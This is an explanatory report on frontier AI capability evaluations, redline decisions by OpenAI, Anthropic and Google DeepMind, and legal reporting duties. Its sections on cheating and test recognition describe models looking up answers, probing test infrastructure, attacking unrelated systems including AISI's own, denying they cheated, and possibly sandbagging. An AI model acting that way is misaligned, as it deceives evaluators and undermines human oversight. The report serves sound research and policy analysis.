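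Agent tasks require the model to do something. The usual example in cybersecurity is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

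AISI turns results like these into a time horizon. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A time horizon is easier to interpret than a percentage score, but it depends on knowing how long experts take. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

Narrow tasks test one skill at a time. A model that can do each step of a cyberattack may still fail to complete the whole attack, which requires doing every step in order without a serious mistake. Testers build simulated networks to find out whether a model can combine its skills.

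### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI tests models on a simulated corporate network, or cyber range, called "The Last Ones". An attack on it has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in.

In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come first, so AISI did not conclude that it was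 bad at attacking such equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the same model from later in its development. In results published in May, this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | True success rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
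| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces part of a public dispute about Mythos Preview to the difference between its checkpoints. Some people had argued that the model was hardly better than GPT-5.5, which was true of the early checkpoint, but Anthropic had given outside users the stronger one. A test report should therefore identify the exact version of the model, and a developer should not release one version based on tests of another.

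The range is easier than most real targets because it has no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The range therefore cannot show whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, which concerns hardened systems. AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time.

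### What ten attempts can show

The right-hand column of the table gives 95% confidence limits. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 had a true success rate of 26%. It would fail any one attempt with probability 0.74, and ten in a row with probability 0.74^10, or about 5%. Ten failures therefore cannot exclude a success rate as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. After *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A tester would need 59 straight failures to bring this limit below 5%, and about 300 to bring it below 1%.

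If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Outside these limits, the result would be unlikely. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in only about 2.5% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about equally rarely.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as six successes to three, in one direction or the other, about a quarter of the time. The evidence for a real improvement is stronger than these counts suggest, because the newer checkpoint also finished a range that the older one could not. The average number of steps completed helps too, because a count of completed attacks treats a model that reaches step 31 the same as one that fails at step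 2.

Small samples are a bigger problem for ruling a capability out than for finding it. An attacker may be able to try again. Even at a true rate of 7%, ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. The developer would have reason to worry wherever in the range from 7% to 65% the true rate lay. Ten failures, by contrast, provide little reassurance. (A defended network changes this calculation, because the first failed attempt may alert the defenders.)

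Running the same test more often would narrow these ranges, and AISI has released a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise. But a thousand runs on "The Last Ones" would still test the model on only one network. To learn how a model performs on networks in general, testers need more networks, which are expensive to build.

### Expert red teaming

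In expert red teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model. A virologist can follow up a surprising answer and recognise advice that sounds right but would fail in the laboratory. An automatic scoring system would probably do neither. The Forum considers both expert red teaming and trials with people slower than automated testing but better evidence about real risk.

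The weakness of red teaming is that the result depends on the experts. A different team might have found more, and there is no comparison group to show what the same people could have done without the model. An expert's success is also little evidence that a novice would succeed, since the expert already knew which questions to ask. Red teaming is best at finding dangers that nobody thought to put in a fixed test. Failing to find a danger is weaker evidence than finding one, particularly if the team had only a week.

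### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

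Participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They used a harmless stand-in for five tasks that together represent the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and no training apart from laboratory safety and a four-hour introduction to AI tools. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off.

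The main measure was whether people completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three-quarters of the time.

The trial leaves open whether the models helped. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio falls within the interval, so the trial did not rule out the effect it was designed to detect. The tasks were much harder than expected, and a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%.

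The AI group did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but meets it among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but 1.4 is probably the best single estimate from the trial. An increase of that size used up the whole tolerance in the invented biological example earlier.

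The participants' experience helps explain why models that do well on biology questions were of limited use. The models often gave them workable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for molecular cloning they frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The AI group's confidence in the models fell during the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

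The trial could understate the danger in some ways. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have been the most useful thing to show a model. But people who used AI more did not do better, so more practice might not have helped. A determined attacker could also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks. In other ways, the work was easier than a real attempt, because the laboratory supplied equipment and materials and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

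The trial's most serious limitation is the age of its models. Most were available by June 2025. GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks of the trial left, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in the final week. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and cannot show what a model from late 2026 would do. Every trial of this kind will have the same problem to some degree. A developer who needs an answer before releasing a model cannot wait for a trial, so trials are better suited to checking whether the cheaper tests make accurate predictions.

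### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

Weak elicitation often shows up in a graph of performance against token budget. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it reflects the size of the budget as well as the model's ability. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", and AISI expects it would have improved further with more. Another sign of weak elicitation is that a second team gets much better results from the same model. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising compute limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move, as well as how capable a given model seems. A developer that sets its buffer from a trend measured on small budgets could therefore make it too narrow.

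Saturation, where every new model passes, is easier to see. AISI's narrow cyber suite includes six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time under the same limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

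A saturated test can no longer rule out a capability or show how far a model exceeds the test. A developer who keeps using one will get the same result for each new model, although the newest may be much more dangerous. Harder tests take time to build. AISI expects ranges without defences to stop distinguishing between the best models soon, only months after the first model finished one.

### Flawed tasks and cheating

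A flawed task can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. If a mistake in the setup makes the task impossible, every model fails and the developer may wrongly conclude that its model is safe. If the task has an unintended shortcut, a model can pass without having the skill being tested. Neither problem is usually visible in the score, so testers find them by reading the record of what the model did.

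In July 2026 AISI reported on what it calls cheating, where a model breaks the rules of a task or goes outside its scope to reach the goal. It examined 475 test runs for each of five models and found that all five had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and more capable models did not cheat more often. The true rates may be higher, since AISI can count only the attempts it noticed. Models looked up answers online, probed the testing software and attacked systems that had nothing to do with the task.

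Asking a model whether it cheated is of little help. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, often did not mention cheating either. AISI checks for cheating with both manual review and an AI monitor. National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* quotes AISI as saying that, as far as it knows, no cheating went undetected in the results it reports.

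Cheating may be a larger problem for other testers. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, examined 22 models on 23 public hacking challenges. Under normal instructions, the models passed in 41.5% of attempts, but in only 26.1% did they pass without cheating. More than a third of the passes were therefore not evidence of hacking skill. Earlier audits had found far less cheating, including one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs. Solutions to the challenges were available online, which is a good reason not to base a redline decision on a public test.

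Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. With the strictest warning, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and much of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. In four models a warning seemed to increase cheating, but this finding is tentative because the 1,518 recorded attempts work out to one per model, task and instruction, or 23 for each model under each instruction.

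Testers should throw out a score that a model obtained by cheating, but keep the record of what the model did. In one AISI test, a setup error made the task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. It had not shown the skill that the task was meant to measure, but it had attempted an unplanned attack on a real target, which is highly relevant to a redline about hacking.

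### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave differently during it. It could deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging, or it could be more careful than usual, which would make its conduct look better than it normally is. A model that believes a network is simulated may also attack it more readily than it would attack a real one, and would harm real victims if it were mistaken.

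There is good evidence that AI agents can work out where they are. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This does not show that the agent would have changed its behaviour because of what it discovered, and evidence of that is much harder to get.

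Sandbagging is difficult to spot because a model that hides an ability gets the same score as a model that lacks it. Testers can look for odd patterns, such as wrong answers to easy questions and correct answers to harder ones on the same subject. They can also retrain the model briefly on a few correct examples. If its score then rises more than such brief training could explain, it probably had the ability already. In December 2025, AISI published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, run as a game between auditors and models built to underperform.

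Developers can read a model's chain of thought for signs that it has noticed a test. A statement that it is probably being tested is useful evidence, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed. The models in AISI's cheating study often broke the rules without writing anything about it, and a model could presumably notice a test without writing about that either. Developers can reduce the risk of being misled by making tests resemble ordinary work and by comparing the results with the model's behaviour in real use. For the most dangerous capabilities, that comparison is possible only after people have started using the model.

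## Deciding that a model has crossed a redline

Test results rarely settle whether a model has crossed a redline, so people inside the company have to interpret them and formally decide. Their decision depends partly on who they are and partly on what they do when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Who decides

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. They put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company. The group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for slower research, such as a laboratory trial. It also reviews a Safeguards Report, which explains how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.

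The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive or a designate makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". Management also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The board can reverse management's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. This arrangement relies heavily on the directors, who probably get most of their information about a model from the managers who want to release it.

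Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the company's threshold for AI research. Since February 2026 Anthropic has explained its decisions in risk reports. According to GovAI, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed depends partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already create. The Trust is an independent body that elects some of the directors. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave it the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

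Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). An AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior management and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, complements the launch reviews. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes two more bodies. One reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and the other, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on the safety of very advanced AI. The GovAI staff member's post, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section "thin" and criticizes it for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. A launch review also comes late if a capability is already dangerous during internal use.

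At all three companies, the people who make the first decision work for an employer that may lose money if the answer is yes.

### Two burdens of proof

Suppose the evidence is mixed, as it was for Heron, the hypothetical model that broke into fourteen practice networks with no security staff. A developer that acts only once someone has shown that a model has the redline capability would do nothing yet, because nobody has seen Heron break into a defended network. A more cautious developer, which acts unless it can rule the capability out, would apply protections to Heron now.

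Waiting for proof that a model has crossed a redline is hard to justify when the proof might be an attack. It also gives the developer a reason to test badly, since a weak test is unlikely to find a dangerous capability. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, weak tests leave the developer with safeguards it might not need, so it has a reason to pay for better tests.

Companies have mostly adopted the cautious standard in writing. OpenAI stated in May 2026 that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, unless it could show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds, even if nobody had shown that the model had crossed one.

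Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In July, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate software. It treated the model as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

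Google DeepMind and xAI followed in August, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog. xAI had released Grok 4 to users in July, before it announced that the model needed safeguards.

According to the post, companies had probably not met the same standard before. They claimed that the preceding generation of models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, lacked dangerous biological capabilities, but the post says they "certainly didn't show that". If the post is right, companies had in effect been waiting for proof of danger while claiming to have ruled it out. The precautionary decisions of 2025 may then reflect a change in the standard as much as in the models.

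In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI had already announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, so it did not have to wait for a test result to start building safeguards.

Nobody can completely rule out any capability in a strong model, so a developer that applied the cautious standard literally would have to treat every new model as Critical for every capability. In practice, the developer must decide how small the probability of a capability has to be before it counts as ruled out.

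### When precaution is worth its cost

As a starting point, suppose the model has the dangerous capability with probability *p*, and safeguards that cost *C* would prevent a loss *L* if it does. The safeguards prevent an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so they are worth applying when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

If the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss, the developer should apply them once the probability of that loss exceeds 1%. Even a developer that is 98% sure the model is harmless would therefore be wrong to release it without them.

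A developer can also use the rule to work out how accurate a test must be. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that its model has the capability at 20%. It runs a test that detects the capability in 90% of models that have it and never gives a false positive, and the result is negative. The remaining probability is (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2.4%. That is still above 1%, so the developer should apply the safeguards. A second negative result from an equally accurate test would lower the probability to about 0.25%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. If the model was deliberately underperforming in both, the second result would provide almost no further evidence.

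The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The safeguards work perfectly. If they prevented only half the loss, the 1% would become 2%.
- *L* is an average over what might happen if the capability is present. A loss of $5 billion could mean a 1 in 20 chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage.
- A dollar of loss matters equally however large the total. Most people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, which argues for acting at a lower probability.
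- The developer must choose now. In reality it can often delay the release and run more tests, which is sensible if the delay is cheap compared with the mistake it might prevent.

Commercial pressure can distort both *C* and *L*. A company naturally counts its lost sales as part of the cost of safeguards, although society loses little if customers buy a similar product elsewhere. It may also count only the part of a disaster's damage that it would have to pay for. Suppose it adds $150 million in lost sales to the cost and expects to pay for a tenth of the damage.

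| What the company counts | Cost of safeguards | Loss prevented | Acts when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the damage, no lost sales | $50 million | $5 billion | 1% |
| All the damage, plus lost sales | $200 million | $5 billion | 4% |
| A tenth of the damage, no lost sales | $50 million | $500 million | 10% |
| A tenth of the damage, plus lost sales | $200 million | $500 million | 40% |

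Nobody in this company has to lie about the test results. A manager could sincerely believe that there is a 30% chance the model is dangerous and still release it without safeguards. The estimate of *p* can drift too, because people who want to release a model will think harder about why an alarming score might be wrong than about why a reassuring one might be. (The pressure can occasionally run the other way, since announcing that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is.)

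No developer is known to have published a calculation like this for a real model, and the inputs would be very rough. Some of the burden on developers can be measured, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A Critical finding imposes a much larger burden because it can halt the model's development.

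### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, based on only a few days of internal results on programming and hacking and the opinions of experts. It called the evaluations preliminary, published no scores, and promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model further. Astra was not involved in the breach of Hugging Face the month before, but the breach probably made OpenAI less inclined to wait for better evidence.

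By 18 August OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, for its latest models intended for release. It was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold, and it blamed the slowdown on both the breach and the Astra finding. Smaller training runs continued, so this fell short of the halt its framework prescribes for a model at Critical. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still only planning the update.

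On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold. Two days later, the company released the model along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gave much of the detail. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some of the tests.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain models | 10 of 22 targets | 1 of 22 |
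| Working out what a program does without its source code (four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (run by Irregular, a security company) | 86 of 226 tasks | 34 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios (run by Irregular) | 9 of 10 solved at least once | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated because Astra might have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a version of the test using 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor on this version too, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

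The most important evidence came from expert-led tests in which Astra attacked real, widely used software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working in parallel. In 29 hours it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found flaws in a hardened operating system, and within 12 hours used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

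These results show that Astra can do something very dangerous, but they fit OpenAI's threshold imperfectly. A model can meet the threshold either by developing working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, using unknown flaws of all severity levels, or by devising and carrying out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Astra arguably did the second in the laboratory, where it started with little more than a goal, though breaking a single program may not count as an end-to-end attack. The evidence that it can break many systems is weaker. OpenAI's experts reported full success against two pieces of software. In Irregular's tests, Astra successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but no fully hardened targets, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. In its public summary, OpenAI wrote that Astra could exploit flaws across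 many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is looser than the threshold's wording about many systems, since it leaves out the severity levels and the word "critical".

OpenAI was still right to make the designation. Its tests give a lower limit on what the model can do, and an attacker could spend much longer than 41 hours on a browser. The cautious standard does not require proof of a strict count of "many", and there is another way to meet the threshold. But OpenAI said that Astra *meets* the threshold, which is a stronger claim than saying it might, and the published evidence leaves some doubt about whether it does.

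The most important decision had come on 7 August. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. By 1 September, when it made the formal designation, it had concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. Under its framework, OpenAI is meant to begin work on safeguards before a formal designation if a model seems likely to cross the redline. This order is good for safety, but it also meant that OpenAI declared the redline crossed only once it was nearly ready to release the model.

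Astra went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in 25 days. The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent began as precautions about biology, where a positive finding is much harder to reach. An expert can let a model attack a copy of a real browser and report the flaws to the browser's makers. Developers can't test for biological weapons capability that directly, so they may have to treat a model as High for years without learning whether it reached that level.

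OpenAI's treatment of Astra's biological abilities shows the difference. Astra passed the alert score on three of four tests for the High threshold, although OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have become too easy. As a precaution, the company treated Astra as High, and said that laboratory trials might eventually change its mind. For the Critical threshold, it relied on four tests of biological design, three of them new, and Astra fell short on all four. In one, Astra had to predict how single changes to a human protein affect its function, and scored 0.40 against an alert score of 0.60.

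OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology. It admits that setting the alert scores was difficult, and for three of the tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The result is reasonable evidence that Astra is below the threshold, but much of the confidence in it depends on four provisional alert scores. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, also reported the first response it had seen earn full marks on a test of evading screening, though its experts doubted that the method was practical.

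### Mythos 5 and the missing expert

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These statements seem to conflict, because CB-2 is about well-resourced attackers.

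The wording of the threshold can reconcile them. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model could help the team significantly, saving it months of reading and laboratory planning, while leaving it just as dependent on the specialist for the hardest decisions. On this reading, Anthropic would have been wrong to declare CB-2 crossed merely because the model was useful.

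The case against the judgment is that a model can remove most of an obstacle without replacing anyone. Suppose 300 people could lead such a project unaided, and 3,000 could with a model's help. A team would still need to recruit one of them, but would have ten times as many candidates. A strict test of replacement would show no change, even though the chance that some team succeeds might have risen a great deal.

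The conclusion also depends on where the burden of proof lies. If Mythos 5 already gives significant help, it is hard to be confident that it could never supply the missing expertise, particularly to people with millions of dollars and months to work. The difference between helping a specialist and replacing one is also hard to measure safely. Anthropic's judgment is a defensible reading of its own wording, but it is less convincing as evidence that the risk is low. A model that significantly helps such attackers needs strong safeguards whether or not that judgment is right.

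### Sixteen researchers and Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was the threshold then in force. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer help rule this out. Anthropic said in the system card that it based its determination primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff.

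The survey asked whether, with three months of better tools and software, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in the respondent's field. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the last five. It reported that each of them had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model after reconsidering. In the final count, 0 of 16 thought the model met the threshold.

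Anthropic had a reason to follow up, because some of the five had also said that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help, or that it had made them only slightly more productive. Those answers are hard to reconcile with a model that could replace a colleague. Outsiders know about the disagreement because the company published the original numbers.

Critics object that Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers would have triggered stricter requirements. Some of the 11 it did not question might also have misunderstood the threshold, or changed their minds after a conversation. The follow-up could therefore move the count in only one direction. Respondents may also have guessed which answer their employer hoped for. The choice of respondents may also have weakened the survey. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure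 roles, while earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. The wider sample is more representative of the staff, but the heaviest users may know better what the model can do.

A bigger problem was the question, because a researcher who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague should have answered no. Sixteen such researchers would have produced the same result, 0 of 16, although each believed the danger was substantial. The survey could show only that staff thought the capability was less likely than not, which is far from ruling it out. By the earlier calculation, a developer facing a potential loss 100 times the cost of its safeguards should act at a probability of 1%.

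A better survey would collect a probability from each person anonymously, then question everyone, or a random sample, about their reasoning. It would also help to give some respondents a real research task and see how far the model gets, since people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

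## Reporting a redline finding to governments and other developers

A developer that finds a redline capability during testing usually has no legal duty to report it promptly to anyone. US law does not broadly require developers to disclose "alarming new capabilities" that have not yet caused concrete harm, as the broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026. California requires large developers to summarise every three months the risks of using their own models internally, and the European Union expects a report by the time a model goes on the market. Neither deadline depends on when the developer found the capability, and no law in either place requires a developer to warn its rivals.

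Most reporting rules are triggered by an incident, such as a death or a break-in, so they do not cover test results. No US law required OpenAI to announce in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

### What the law requires

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
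| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; internal-use summaries only from those with revenue above $500 million | Developers above similar computing and revenue lines | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | No duty specific to AI; general duties for public companies and firms that lose personal data |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident; any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A safety incident | Passing the computing line; release; a serious incident | A material cybersecurity incident; a data breach; the planned release of a top model (voluntary) |
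| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries every three months | 72 hours | Two weeks for the computing line; by release for the model report; 2 to 15 days for incidents | Four business days for a material incident; up to 30 days' access before release |
| Who sees it | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | Investors or affected people; for model reviews, a group led by the National Security Agency |
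| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for declining a review |

**California.** The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
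- A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

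A redline finding fits none of these rules. Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone is harmed, and it concerns what a model did, so a high score on a hacking test would not meet it.

The Hugging Face breach showed how much the definition leaves out. OpenAI's agents had attacked the company for more than two days, but a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI found that only the rule on deception could apply, and doubted that the breach met all of that rule's conditions.

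A stranger omission is that SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights until somebody is hurt, even if the model can help make biological weapons. The Legislature could have used wider wording, since the act's whistleblower protections use a definition that includes thefts causing only property damage.

In its findings, the Legislature described incident reports as a way for the government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But for the most part, the rule it wrote requires a report only after harm has occurred.

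The three-monthly summaries come closer to a duty to report findings. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, and this should include any serious redline finding. But the developer can propose another "reasonable schedule", so the state may wait longer than three months. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them. SB 53 expressly allows the office to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but does not mention the summaries there. The state could learn that a model can break into hospital networks and still lack clear authority to warn the people who protect them.

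SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which can turn a voluntary promise to notify the government into an enforceable one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, committed the company to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline. Google has said only that it "aims" to share information with authorities about a model that has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, so a violation would be much harder to prove.

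The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use this part of the law in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI disputed the claim. Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so a watchdog can only complain. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company with a frontier model has to report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

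New York based much of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on California's law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Ziosi, 2026), also counts Illinois among the states that SB 53 has inspired. New York's main addition is a shorter deadline, which requires a developer to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened. This does not speed up the reporting of test results that do not count as incidents.

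Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission then knows a powerful model is coming, but it may know nothing about the model's dangerous capabilities. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice describe these capabilities in a Model Report, which they send to the AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. A signatory acting in good faith may send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one.

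Providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into a series of deadlines for the initial report:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A company that has not signed the Code still has to report, but these fixed deadlines do not bind it.

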